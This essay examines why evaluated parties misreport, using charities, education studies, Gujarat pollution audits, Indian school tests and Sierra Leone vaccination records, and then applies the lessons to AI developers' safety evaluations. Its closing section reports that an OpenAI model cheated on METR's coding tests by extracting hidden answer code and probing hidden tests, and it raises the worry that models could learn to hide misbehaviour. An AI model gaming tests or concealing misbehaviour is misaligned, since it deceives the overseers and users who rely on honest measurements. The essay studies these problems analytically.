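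Organisations reported no fundraising costs in 16% of the yearly forms, and the costs seemed too low in another 20%. The true share could be higher, because an organisation with plenty of other donations could leave out its telephone campaign without the researchers noticing. The figures cover only organisations that used telephone firms, including police and fire support groups, so they don't show how common the problem is among all charities.

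### Mistakes and motives

Krishnan and her colleagues thought that some of the misreporting was deliberate. They estimated how strongly each charity's donations and managers' pay depended on its reported spending, and found more misreporting where there was more to gain. Deliberate misreporting would produce this pattern, but the pattern does not show what any manager intended.

Keating and colleagues put more weight on poor accounting as an explanation. Misreporting was more common in small organisations and in those with simpler accounts. A volunteer treasurer who receives a cheque for $6,250 may write down $6,250 without knowing that the rules require two larger numbers, a mistake that happens to improve the ratio. Organisations without an audit also misreported more often, but this fits either explanation, because auditors correct honest errors and make lying riskier.

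Yetman's later research gives better evidence of confusion. Since 2008 the form has included a question about whether anyone stole or misused the charity's assets. About 5% of the organisations in her sample ticked the box for something else, such as selling a building. Falsely reporting a theft would not impress donors, so some of the people who fill in the form clearly misunderstand it. In the same unpublished work, donors punished charities less for a theft when the charities explained it openly, as the theory of disclosure predicts.

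The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Study Examines Causes Behind Reporting Errors on Federal Tax Returns* (2005) reports that charities sometimes hid fundraising costs deliberately, but just as often lacked the resources to track them. Krishnan and colleagues found fewer false reports among charities that paid an outside accountant, though those charities may have been more careful to begin with. They also found fewer after a new accounting standard, SOP 98-2, which governs when a charity can count part of a fundraising cost as programme spending. Clearer rules and better bookkeeping would reduce honest mistakes.

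A charity that reports zero fundraising costs can harm other charities even if it did not mean to mislead anyone. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Charities' Zero-Sum Filing Game* points out that charities reporting their costs accurately are at a disadvantage when they compete for gifts. If donors believe that fundraising can be free, a charity that reports spending 31 cents for each dollar raised looks wasteful.

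### When the developer pays for the study

A charity can account for every dollar and still achieve little. Yetman gives the example of a food bank that buys a lot of food but fails to get it to hungry people. The person who designed a programme often pays for or carries out the study of whether it works.

American schools choose reading and mathematics programmes partly on the basis of studies by the programmes' developers and by outsiders. Wolf, Morrison and colleagues (2020), in *Average effect sizes in developer-commissioned and independent evaluations*, compared the two kinds of study in the What Works Clearinghouse, a government collection of education research. They found substantially larger effects when the developer had carried out or commissioned the study.

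The researchers' summary, *Effect Sizes Larger in Developer-Commissioned Studies than in Independent Studies* (2020), reports that developers' studies found effects 1.7 times as large on average as independent studies of the same programme, after adjusting for differences between the studies. The researchers compared studies of the same programme because developers with good programmes may be the ones who pay for studies, which could otherwise explain the larger effects.

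An effect size expresses the gain in standard deviations, a measure of how widely pupils' scores vary. If independent studies of a reading programme found an effect of 0.15, a typical pupil in the programme would score better than about 56% of pupils outside it. The developer's studies would find an effect of about 0.26, enough to score better than 60%. A school choosing between two programmes could easily pick the worse one if its developer had paid for its study and the other programme's study was independent.

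Developers can produce a gap of this size without changing any figures. If four studies of a programme find effects of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the average is 0.15. If the developer releases only the best two, the published average is 0.25, about 1.7 times as high. A government or foundation that pays for a study usually expects a report whatever the outcome, while a developer can decide not to release one. Wolf and colleagues found some evidence that developers were more likely than independent researchers to withhold disappointing results, but acknowledged that the cause of the gap was still unclear.

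### Bias or better delivery

In 2009, the criminologist Manuel Eisner offered two explanations for why independent trials of programmes to prevent crime and violence often found smaller effects than the developers' own trials. In what he called the cynical view, developers have money or a reputation at stake, and this affects how they design studies, analyse data and choose what to publish, whether or not they are aware of it. In the high-fidelity view, developers find larger effects because the programme actually works better when they are there to train the staff and correct problems, such as a teacher skipping a lesson.

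If better delivery fully explains the difference in results, the evaluation bias, λ, is zero in both kinds of study, and each has correctly measured the programme's effect under a different quality of delivery.

A trial could separate the two explanations by having one group deliver the programme and another measure its results. The developer's trainers would support the programme in a randomly chosen half of the schools, and ordinary staff would run it alone in the rest. An outside researcher would test all the pupils and publish every result. If the schools with the developer's trainers did better, delivery would explain at least part of the gap. If they did no better, bias would be the more likely cause. Researchers could also give the data from one trial to both the developer and an outsider to see whether they reached the same answer.

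The comparison by Wolf and colleagues can't show whether bias explains the better results in developer-commissioned studies, because developers who commission a study may also deliver the programme more carefully. The withholding of unfavourable results suggests bias, but better delivery could also contribute.

EdCentral reports that a later study by Wolf covered 373 studies with 1,553 effect sizes. It compared effects on independent tests with effects on tests made by the programme's developer or by the researchers who ran the study. Effects were larger on tests written by people who might have a stake in the programme. Differences in how faithfully schools delivered the programme, the quality of the studies and the kinds of pupils in them did not explain this.

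The two kinds of test seemed to measure partly different skills. If a programme teaches forty words and the developer's test asks about those forty, pupils will do better on it than on a general vocabulary test. A developer may have good reason to check whether pupils learned what the programme taught, but as in Texarkana, the result could mislead a school that wants better readers. This finding counts against the idea that better delivery explains the larger effects on developers' tests. It doesn't show how much of the 1.7-fold gap comes from differences between tests, because that comparison grouped studies by who commissioned them.

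For a school that will run the programme without the developer, the independent figure is the better forecast of its results, whichever of Eisner's explanations is correct.

### The reputation trap

Funders' demand for proof can also change what charities do. *The Reputation Trap of NGO Accountability* (Gent, Crescenzi and colleagues, 2014) describes how an able charity may choose small, visible successes over more lasting work to keep its funding.

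In the model, a funder wants to support able charities but can't tell which ones are able. It sees only whether a charity achieved a clear success of its own during the year. Only an able charity can do so, and only if it works for it and is lucky. Because staff come and go, a charity that was able last year may not be able now, so it has to keep proving itself.

Suppose an able charity that aims for a quick success achieves one half the time. Each year there is also a 20% chance of an upheaval in its staff, after which it is equally likely to be able or weak. After a success, the foundation is 90% sure that the charity is able. If μ is its confidence before a year without a success, its confidence afterwards is

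0.8 × 0.5μ/(1 − 0.5μ) + 0.1

The fraction is the chance that the charity was able but unlucky. The 0.8 is the chance that its staff stayed the same, and the 0.1 is the chance that an upheaval has left it able. One year without a success lowers the foundation's confidence that the charity is able from 90% to 75%, a second to 58% and a third to 43%. If a year's grant costs $100,000 and the foundation values a success at $400,000, the grant is worth making only when the foundation's confidence is at least 50%, so the charity loses its funding after the third year.

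Suppose the charity instead spends those three years training villagers to repair their water pumps. More pumps work, but the government and other charities were helping too, so the foundation can't tell whose work made the difference and sees three years without a success. A charity that expects this will drill new wells instead.

Gent and colleagues think this has happened with boreholes, the narrow wells that many water charities drill. A borehole is cheap and quick to drill, and the charity can clearly claim it as its own. World Vision, a large international charity, counted a borehole as a success if it had water in it when drilling finished. In three communities in Mali, people were using 41% of the boreholes, but only 10% provided the minimum flow that the World Health Organization recommends. Research before drilling can identify places where wells are likely to run dry, and training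 helps villagers keep the pumps working, but neither gives a charity much to show at the end of a grant.

If a charity reports forty boreholes with water in them, and an evaluator visiting that week would find the same, the report is accurate. The multitask model doesn't explain why the charity chose to drill, because nobody paid it per borehole. It drills because a funder that doubts its ability will treat the boreholes as evidence that it is competent. The charity would be misreporting only if it expected most of the wells to fail and let the funder believe they would last.

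There is little evidence that short grants cause charities to keep drilling wells. Gent and colleagues found no charities with long grants to compare with those on short ones, and charities may keep drilling simply because people need water now. Results also vary. World Vision said that 87% of the wells it had built in one part of Ghana since 1995 still provided enough safe water in 2012, while other researchers put the failure rate for charities' boreholes in the same area at 40%.

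Their second case is the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a Swiss organisation that mediates in wars. It had planned to begin in East Timor but chose the Indonesian region of Aceh, where it would be the only mediator and could take the credit. It arranged a pause in the fighting in 2000, and its funding rose by about a quarter the next year. A ceasefire followed in December 2002 and collapsed the following May. Gent and colleagues say the Centre escaped the trap, because even short ceasefires can help to bring peace, but elsewhere in the paper they say the agreements did not produce lasting results. It is hard to predict which charities will fall into the trap if a five-month ceasefire counts as lasting progress and a well that runs for two years does not.

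They suggest longer grants, which would give charities time for slow work before having to prove themselves again. But funders would also take longer to discover that a charity was no good.

### What charity leaders in Kampala said

In confidential interviews in Kampala, Uganda, 34 charity directors and staff described pressures much like these. Several complained that donors paid for projects of about three years when social change takes far longer. One organisation spent most of its money on radio dramas and similar materials, which reach people without direct contact, but its donor wanted to know how many people it had reached. Its staff ended up looking for numbers that had little to do with their main work. One reason for such requests, according to MacLeod, is that many donors want to add up the results of different projects to show their total impact.

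Some of the charity leaders interviewed saw a published evaluation mainly as publicity, and one said the reader who mattered most was the next potential supporter. Another admitted that, to get a grant, they would probably do shoddy work and invent a success story, even if the evaluation was going to be published.

These interviews are weak evidence of misreporting. The interviewer found the leaders through charity networks and by approaching offices in the street, so the leaders may not be typical even of Kampala. Charity leaders have an obvious reason to blame donors, and the study includes no donors' accounts. The interviewer sorted the answers to fit theories chosen in advance, and said that the interviews couldn't test whether charities biased their reports. The confession about a success story came from one person and described what they would do, not what they had done. The interviews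 are more useful for showing how a donor's choice of measure can shape an evaluation before anyone collects data.

### More charities, less supervision

*Bad NGOs?* (Burani and Manna, 2026) presents a theoretical model in which competition among charities improves the work that donors can see but makes hidden misconduct worse.

Charities in the model compete for a fixed amount of donations. Each charity pays a worker a bonus for good work and decides how closely to supervise the worker. The worker may also do something harmful that neither the charity nor its donors can observe directly, such as abusing the people the charity is supposed to help. Donors can see how good the project is and how closely the charity supervises its staff, and they give more to charities that supervise well.

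In the simplest version, where a worker's misconduct neither helps nor hinders their good work, the chance that a charity chooses of catching misconduct is

[1/n + k(D − v)]/(1 − k²)

Here n is the number of charities, k is the punishment for a worker who is caught, D is the harm to the charity's reputation, and v is what the worker gains from misconduct. With invented values of 0.5 for k, 0.9 for D and 0.4 for v, four competing charities would each catch 67% of misconduct, and ten would each catch 47%. The amount of misconduct would rise from about 0.07 to 0.17 on the model's scale. Charities catch less because each has a smaller share of donations to protect, while supervision costs the same. They also offer workers larger bonuses as they compete for donors, which improves the projects.

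Burani and Manna had in mind the scandal at Oxfam, a British charity whose senior staff in Haiti were accused of paying for sex after the 2010 earthquake. After The Times published the story in 2018, about 7,000 people stopped their regular donations, and the charity lost roughly £16 million within months. The head of the Charity Commission, the regulator, said that Oxfam should have been "fuller and franker" with donors and regulators, and that a wish to protect its reputation had influenced how it handled the allegations. Reported cases rose after Oxfam strengthened its rules. Its international director attributed the rise to the better system, but a donor who judged charities by their reported cases would have preferred the old one.

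Burani and Manna's model is about misconduct and assumes that donors see the quality of projects correctly, so it doesn't predict false evaluation results. A charity with a smaller share of donations might also spend less on checking its own figures, but they did not study that. They recommend that governments use multi-year grants and pooled donor funds to reduce competition for funding.

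## Which changes have made reports more truthful?

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories that could cause serious pollution must send the regulator an audit every year. Each factory chooses and pays an audit firm, which visits for about a day in each of three seasons, samples the waste water and chimney smoke, and reports the readings.

The state's High Court set up these audits in 1996 and tried to limit the conflict of interest. A firm can't audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and the regulator can ban it for filing a false report. Even so, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that factories, auditors and the regulator all considered the reports unreliable. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile factory, the most common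 kind in the study, cost around 40,000, so some auditors were probably inventing readings.

### The Gujarat experiment

The regulator let the researchers change the rules for two years. They randomly selected 233 of the 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat that needed this kind of audit for the new rules and kept the other 240 under the old ones. At the 233 factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, as some proposals for auditing AI developers would do. Staff from engineering colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks of the first.

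In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees an audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. Late that year, the colleges also back-checked some factories audited under the old rules, without warning their auditors, so the researchers could compare reported and true pollution in both groups.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust in chimney smoke. The back-checks found that 59% did. Most of the auditors' readings were just low enough to pass.

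| Particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Back-checks | 19% | 14% |

The back-checks did not show this cluster. They would have if it had been real, whether because factories cleaned their smoke only as much as they had to or because the regulator had set a limit that most of them could just meet.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 85% of readings for all pollutants together were within the limits, but back-checks found that 56% were. So about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance. The new rules cut that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

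Pollution also fell. When researchers surveyed the factories about six months after the last audits, those under the new rules were emitting 0.21 standard deviations less on average than those under the old rules. The estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range from almost nothing to 0.4, and part of it comes from a few extremely dirty factories under the old rules. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings reduced the effect to 0.11. Almost all of the improvement was in waste water.

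The share of readings within the limits hardly changed, because the factories that cleaned up were the dirtiest ones and many were still over the limit afterwards. The dirtiest factories had more reason to clean up because a truthful report was much more likely to bring them severe penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a factory's power in over 70% of cases when a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% when it was less than one and a half times the limit.

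The new rules had no clear effect on how many factories failed to file audit reports. In both groups, about three in ten filed none in a given year. Some had closed or said the requirement didn't apply to them, but others chose to risk the penalty.

### Why the auditors changed

Some audit firms worked under both the old and new rules at the same time, nine out of 42 in the first year and 15 out of 34 in the second. Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm's readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance under the new rules. The difference is therefore probably not only due to the new scheme attracting better auditors by paying almost twice the usual price.

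A firm's skill and honesty can't explain a difference between two reports it wrote in the same season, and neither can the extra income, which would have helped it do better work at all its factories. The two jobs differed in who had hired the firm and who might check its readings, and the model of a dependent evaluator predicts roughly this effect on its reports. The evidence is weaker when the comparison also accounts for the back-checks, because fewer factories had them. The estimated effect is then 0.15 standard deviations with a standard error of 0.10, so it could be due to chance.

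The experiment can't show which change mattered most, because the researchers introduced random assignment, flat fees and back-checks together. They did this partly because they had too few factories to test each change separately, and partly because they doubted that some of the changes would work alone. If factories still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would bring in business. If nobody repeated the readings, an auditor could collect the fee and invent them, or take a bribe from the factory.

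The effect of the bonus is easier to isolate because the bonus came a year later. At the start of the second year, reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations under the new rules and stayed roughly flat under the old ones. This is weaker evidence than the main result because every auditor in the scheme became eligible for the bonus at once, so another change at the same time could explain the rise.

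The bonus was also smaller than the cost of honest work. Sampling and laboratory fees came to about 20,000 rupees a factory, while an auditor who dropped from the best-paid group to the worst lost 17,500. An auditor who cared only about that year's income could therefore still have made slightly more by inventing every reading. Auditors probably also feared that the regulator would ban them, or that they would get no more work from the scheme. Tentative support for this comes from the factories under the old rules, where firms that had recently had a back-check reported more accurately.

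On 23 January 2015, the regulator changed its rules in response to the study. According to 3ie, a non-profit that helped fund the experiment, the new guidelines called for random assignment of auditors and a second check of their work. 3ie doesn't mention a central pool or a bonus. If the state left those out, the experiment is a poor guide to how well the reform should work, because nobody tested the other two measures on their own. The experiment also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that back-checkers might eventually start to collude with the auditors.

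### School tests with nothing at stake

Unlike Gujarat's auditors, who had clients to please, teachers in Madhya Pradesh, a large state in central India, had no obvious reason to misreport. Every year since 2011, the state has tested all of the roughly seven million pupils in the first eight grades of its government schools. The results don't affect teachers' pay or decide which pupils move up a grade. Teachers supervise the test in their own schools and usually mark it too.

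In *Myths of Official Measurement*, Singh and Berg (2024) checked the January 2017 results. A month after the official test, researchers visited 283 schools and gave pupils some of the same multiple-choice questions under proper supervision.

| Correct answers to the same questions | Official test | Retest |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 64% | 25% |
| Hindi | 72% | 38% |

Observers who watched the official test in 51 classrooms saw copying in 50 of them. In 20 classrooms, the teacher left the room for part of the test. Teachers also gave hints and helped pupils rub out wrong answers. Pupils may also have tried harder in the official test, or forgotten their revision by the time of the retest.

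A change in the eighth grade also points to cheating. In 2017, the state gave these pupils several versions of the test booklet, which made copying harder, and sent their answers to another school for marking. In mathematics, official scores were about 54 percentage points too high in the seventh grade and about half that in the eighth. In Hindi, they were about 36 points too high in the seventh grade and 9 in the eighth. The state didn't assign the precautions at random, but it's hard to see why eighth graders would forget so much less than seventh graders.

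Teachers inflated the scores even though nobody paid them to. One teacher said that if the school admitted its pupils' real level, an official would arrive "with a stick" and demand an explanation. He also said that each office took credit for the good results before passing them up to the next. The supervisors had their own superiors to answer to, so false scores suited them as well.

Schools with high official scores still tended to do well in the retest, so a ministry could have used those scores to find its weakest schools, though not to learn how much their pupils knew. Singh and Berg suspect the ranking stayed informative because officials paid attention only to grades. If the state began to reward schools for their rank, teachers would have a reason to distort that too, as Campbell's law predicts.

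### Tablets instead of paper

The government of another state, Andhra Pradesh, wanted to send parents report cards comparing local schools, so it needed scores it could trust. In *Myths of Official Measurement*, Singh (2020) tested whether tablets would help.

In February 2019, fourth-grade pupils in one district took tests in mathematics, English and Telugu, the state's main language. Singh randomly assigned groups of neighbouring schools to paper or tablets, and 768 schools used paper while 1,694 used tablets. The paper schools ran the tests themselves, but they had three versions of each booklet and sent the answers away for marking. In the tablet schools, an outside official brought and collected the tablets, pupils saw one question at a time, and teachers couldn't correct the answers later.

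Within two weeks, researchers gave a supervised paper retest in 117 of the schools. The official paper scores were 16 to 20 percentage points higher than the retest scores. The tablet scores were 2 to 4 points lower than the retest scores, a difference that could be due to chance or to pupils' inexperience with tablets. Singh needed the retest to tell whether the gap between paper and tablet scores came from cheating or from children struggling with an unfamiliar device.

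Here too, the remedy combined two changes. The tablets made copying harder, and an outsider brought them and was present during the test. A government that bought tablets and left them with the teachers might not get the same result.

Singh also tried a statistical check that researchers had developed in Italy, which looks for classrooms with high marks, few blanks and suspiciously similar answers. It flagged 38–43% of the classrooms tested on paper in each subject, but only 2–5% of those tested on tablets. Singh then checked the method against the retest. In flagged schools, official scores were 17 to 21 points too high, and in the others they were about right. Stockholm School of Economics' *Improving administrative data at scale* suggests that governments could use such methods to protect tests on a large scale. The methods need only the answers that schools already submit, so they should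 cost much less than retesting. However, they can't prove that a particular class cheated, and teachers who knew what the software looked for could vary the answers they gave out.

Ordinary inspections seem to have done much less. Singh found very little evidence that schools with more official visits cheated less. Officials may have visited the worst schools more often, which would hide any benefit. But an inspector who visits on a day other than test day doesn't learn whether the school's test scores are true.

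### Tracing vaccinations in Sierra Leone

The studies of Gavi's payments couldn't show who had inflated the figures. IPA's *Strengthening State Capacity in Health with Administrative Data in Sierra Leone* describes how the economist Anne Karing looked for errors at each stage between the clinics and the ministry. Between 2016 and 2018, surveyors visited the families of 14,062 children under two who lived near 120 randomly chosen clinics. They asked which vaccines each child had received, copied the child's growth card and compared the answers with the clinic's register.

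Researchers gave clinics a new register designed to make nurses record each vaccination on the spot. Nurses found it harder to fill in from memory or before giving the injection. The new register was correct for 72% of children, but a follow-up survey of 1,343 children found that the government's own register was correct for 79%.

Most clinics made random mistakes, but staff at a sizeable minority deliberately inflated the number of vaccinations in the government register. A new register halved over-reporting. It also increased by 12 percentage points the share of vaccinations that nurses failed to record, because many still wrote up their records later and the new form made that difficult. A foundation that paid for each recorded child might still prefer the new register, since it would pay for fewer invented children. A ministry deciding how many vaccines to order could be worse off, because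 more of the vaccinations given would be missing from the register.

In Sierra Leone, the largest discrepancies were in the monthly summaries that clinics sent to their districts, in which some numbers were too high and others too low. District officials then passed the figures to the ministry fairly accurately. Most of the errors therefore began in the clinics, though this doesn't show where the exaggeration began in the countries that Gavi had paid years earlier.

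These accuracy rates are probably better than normal, because the researchers trained clinic staff, gave them feedback and offered them a little phone credit for doing the work properly, which included keeping good records. Every clinic in the study got this help, so the study can't show how much it improved the records. District teams were supposed to check every clinic's records each quarter, but some didn't, and blamed a lack of money and staff.

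### When reporting makes projects worse

The researchers in Sierra Leone advised charities and funders not to add more forms to health programmes, because clinic staff had too little time or motivation to fill them in. The political scientist Dan Honig made a broader argument against control from above in *When Reporting Undermines Performance* (2019). He studied more than 14,000 projects by nine aid agencies. Politicians or governing boards tightly controlled some of these agencies, while others had more freedom to make their own decisions.

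Honig reasoned that an agency under tight control has to keep producing numbers for its superiors, so its staff prefer measurable goals and hesitate to abandon a plan that no longer fits. He expected this to do the most harm where conditions change quickly, so he compared countries by how fragile their governments were. The more fragile the government, the worse the projects of tightly controlled agencies did compared with those of freer ones.

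Suppose a flood cuts off three of the charity's ten clinics. The nurses could follow the families to a camp and vaccinate the children there, but the grant counts only children on the clinics' registers. The foundation's board would have to approve any change, and it doesn't meet for three months. The monthly figures might be accurate, but the rule about which children count would keep the nurses in empty clinics.

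Honig measured each project's success by the rating it received in its agency's evaluation system. Such ratings can be too generous, as the German agencies' success rates suggested. Comparing an agency's projects across countries would remove this problem if the agency were equally generous everywhere, but evaluators may visit dangerous countries less often. If freer agencies then rated their projects there more generously, those projects would only appear to cope better. The study also covered only nine agencies, which differ in more than how tightly their superiors control them.

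Honig's findings are compatible with the Gujarat experiment. He studied whether projects succeeded, not whether reports were true, and the control he described differs from a back-check. An engineer who back-checks a factory by taking a second sample of its waste water needs hardly any of the factory's time and doesn't tell the manager how to make the water cleaner. Weekly reports and requests for permission take up staff time and limit what people can do, without necessarily revealing whether anyone is lying. A funder persuaded by both studies might ask for fewer reports and spend some of the savings on checking them.

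The two studies differ on what will happen if a funder uses accurate figures to control a project more tightly. In Gujarat this worked because reducing pollution was a sensible goal throughout the experiment. In a civil war, a target can become useless within weeks, and truthful reports would then make it easier to hold staff to the wrong target.

### What the successes had in common

In Gujarat, a second engineer could sample the same chimney, and in Andhra Pradesh, a researcher could ask the same child the same question again. The second measurement had to come soon, before the smoke changed or the pupils learned more. Half of the back-checks under the new rules in Gujarat took place within ten days of the audit, and Singh finished his retests within two weeks. A funder could not use a second visit to check whether a short ceasefire had helped to bring peace to Aceh.

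The second measurement was also affordable, largely because the checkers needed only a sample. The colleges repeated one reading in five, and Singh retested fewer than 5% of the schools. Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 a factory, including what factories spent on reducing pollution, and had benefits of about $7,300. They call these numbers far from definitive. Checking costs much more when the result takes years to appear, as it does for a charity that wants to know whether its wells will last.

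The body that receives the reports also has to want accurate ones. Gujarat's regulator helped to run the experiment and later rewrote its rules, and Andhra Pradesh needed accurate scores for its report cards. Madhya Pradesh let researchers into its classrooms, where they saw pupils copying on the state's test. India's central government had already named that test a national best practice, and it still went on to plan similar tests across the country. Singh and Berg think officials there earn more credit for running a programme than for what it achieves.

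All of these governments agreed to be studied, so we can learn little from the studies about principals that would have refused. Some principals may appear not to care about the truth because they have stopped expecting it. Before the experiment, Gujarat's regulator barely reviewed the audits because it assumed they were false. Factories went to court to have the audit requirement abolished, arguing that the regulator never followed up on the reports.

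## What does an AI developer gain from a reassuring safety evaluation?

An AI developer answers to several parties at once when it publishes a safety evaluation, and each can reward a reassuring result in a different way. A factory in Gujarat, by contrast, had one regulator to satisfy and always wanted a low pollution reading.

Regulators can demand more tests, require disclosure or restrict a model. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, point out that regulators can't directly observe what a model can do, so they act on published results, incident reports and news coverage. A developer whose models look safe is less likely to face these measures.

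Customers also find safety hard to judge. A bank soon learns whether a model writes good code, but not whether a skilled attacker could make it leak client data. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that weak outside scrutiny holds back the use of AI in high-stakes work. A developer that convinces cautious buyers its model is safe could therefore gain a new market.

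Investors worry about scandals and blocked products. In its October 2026 prospectus for selling shares to the public, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, warned that failing to manage safety risks could harm its brand and finances, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

Most people will never read a system card, but they can vote for stricter laws or oppose a new data centre, and a serious accident could hurt them even if they never use the product. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complained that the prospectus had little about the risks to people other than investors. An investor mainly needs to know how much an accident would harm the company, which may be much less than it would harm the public.

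A reassuring result also avoids delay. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that Anthropic's revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, which is about $5.7 billion a month. If delaying a new model by a month cost the company 5% of that month's revenue, it would lose more than $280 million.

### High scores for skill, low scores for danger

The clinic charity wants all its numbers to be high, but an AI developer wants high scores for skill and low scores for danger. Both scores often depend on the same ability. A model that knows a lot of biology is more useful both to a drug company and to someone who wants to make a weapon.

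When OpenAI launched GPT-5.6, it advertised that the strongest version came within one point of a rival model on a general index of ability and finished tasks in 61% less time. It also said the model came with the company's "most robust safeguards to date". Both claims can be true, because safeguards can block dangerous uses of a skilled model. But a developer that makes both claims can gain by overstating its safeguards as well as by understating the model's danger.

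Sometimes a developer gains by advertising danger, since a model that could do great harm must be powerful. Warnings may also help it argue for rules that would bind its competitors, or protect it if shareholders later complain that they weren't told of the risks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic told investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But after reading the same prospectus, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) thought the company was playing down the danger to sound like a normal business (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*). Readers therefore can't correct for a developer's interests by assuming that every danger is a little worse than the developer claims.

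### The choices behind a danger score

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its model could help a novice make a biological weapon. Staff can test this in an afternoon by giving the model multiple-choice questions, or spend months watching novices use it in a laboratory. The model might answer the questions well even if the novices fail at the laboratory work.

The developer also decides how much effort to put into elicitation, which means drawing out the model's best performance on a test. Its engineers may spend weeks finding the best prompts and tools for a coding test that customers will read about. If they put less work into testing whether the model can help someone build weapons, it will probably score lower, which suits the company because the model looks safer.

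The number of attempts can matter just as much. If a model solves a dangerous task one time in ten, it has a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts. A developer could accurately report either 10% or 65% for the same model.

The developer has to decide when to stop testing. Suppose a model's true score is exactly on the limit, and random variation puts half of all test runs below it. A developer that stops at the first result below the limit has an 87.5% chance of getting one within three runs. It can also test an early version of the model and continue training afterwards.

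Companies may have good reasons for giving themselves more freedom over testing. The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes two such changes from October 2024. Anthropic allowed six months of improvements to a model between full assessments instead of three, because the shorter interval had forced staff to prioritize frequent evaluations. It also stopped relying on tests chosen in advance, which might miss new risks or be too strict, and instead required staff to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. This makes it easier to adopt better tests as they appear, but removes some of the protection of pre-registration.

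### Three scores for the same model

In June 2026, METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, found that the scoring rule alone could completely change its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR was trying to measure the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

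The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In another, it used its early submissions to get information about the hidden tests that would decide its score.

| How METR scored cheating | Time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
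| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

For example, suppose a model makes ten attempts at long tasks, succeeding honestly in three, cheating in four and failing in three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% (three out of six) if the cheating attempts are excluded. The time horizon depends on where the success rate falls to 50%, so the scoring rule determines whether these tasks are beyond the model's horizon, within it or exactly on it. In METR's test, excluding the cheating attempts also removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

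A customer who wants a program written properly should count cheating as failure. Someone who fears that a model will bypass its restrictions might see the same exploit as evidence of skill, though not the skill the task was designed to measure. A developer could quote 270 hours to customers and 11.3 hours to a regulator without changing any of the data.

The case shows how much discretion a tester has, but it isn't evidence that anyone misreported, because METR published all three figures and said that none was a robust measurement. Testers also have discretion before scoring, when they choose the wording of prompts and tasks, which METR thinks can affect how often a model cheats.

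METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and was below the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. METR couldn't determine this from the time horizon, so it relied on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI progress. That conclusion may well be right, but someone who read only "below the threshold" wouldn't know that the main measurement had failed.

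People can draw different conclusions from the same clear number. OpenAI reported that in about one in 400 coding tasks from its employees' work, the model did something that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. In its system card, OpenAI said that misbehaviour was more common than in earlier models but still low in absolute terms. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported such open misbehaviour. METR might worry more if later models showed much less misbehaviour, because those models could have learned to hide it.

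### What happens above a safety threshold

A developer benefits from staying below a safety threshold, and it benefits more when crossing the threshold would have worse consequences for the company. From 2023, Anthropic's policy linked levels of dangerous ability to safeguards, and the company said it would pause if a model reached a level before the safeguards were ready. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that an escape clause let the company relax the safeguards if competitors did not take similar precautions.

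The next safeguards would probably have had to protect Anthropic's models from theft by government hackers. Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy's rewrite, thought this was impossible in the time available unless the company paused, perhaps for years. Karnofsky (2026), *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant abilities, though he didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls. He had reason to emphasise the old policy's faults because he was defending a change he had worked for, but the admission was also awkward for his own employer.

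Pressure has more influence when the evidence is unclear. Anthropic (2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models passed most of its quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests didn't show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.

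The penalty needed to deter a developer from misreporting a result depends on how much the true result would cost it. If crossing a threshold would trigger a pause costing $10 billion, and there is a 10% chance that someone will discover a false "below the threshold" report, the penalty has to exceed $90 billion. If crossing the threshold would only require $100 million of safeguards, a penalty of just over $900 million is enough at the same chance of discovery.

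Anthropic's history partly supports this reasoning. In May 2025 the company introduced stricter safeguards because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk from biological and chemical weapons was low. Nine months later, Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. It had chosen caution when the evidence was unclear and the safeguards were manageable. This one decision doesn't show what it would have done if caution had required a pause.

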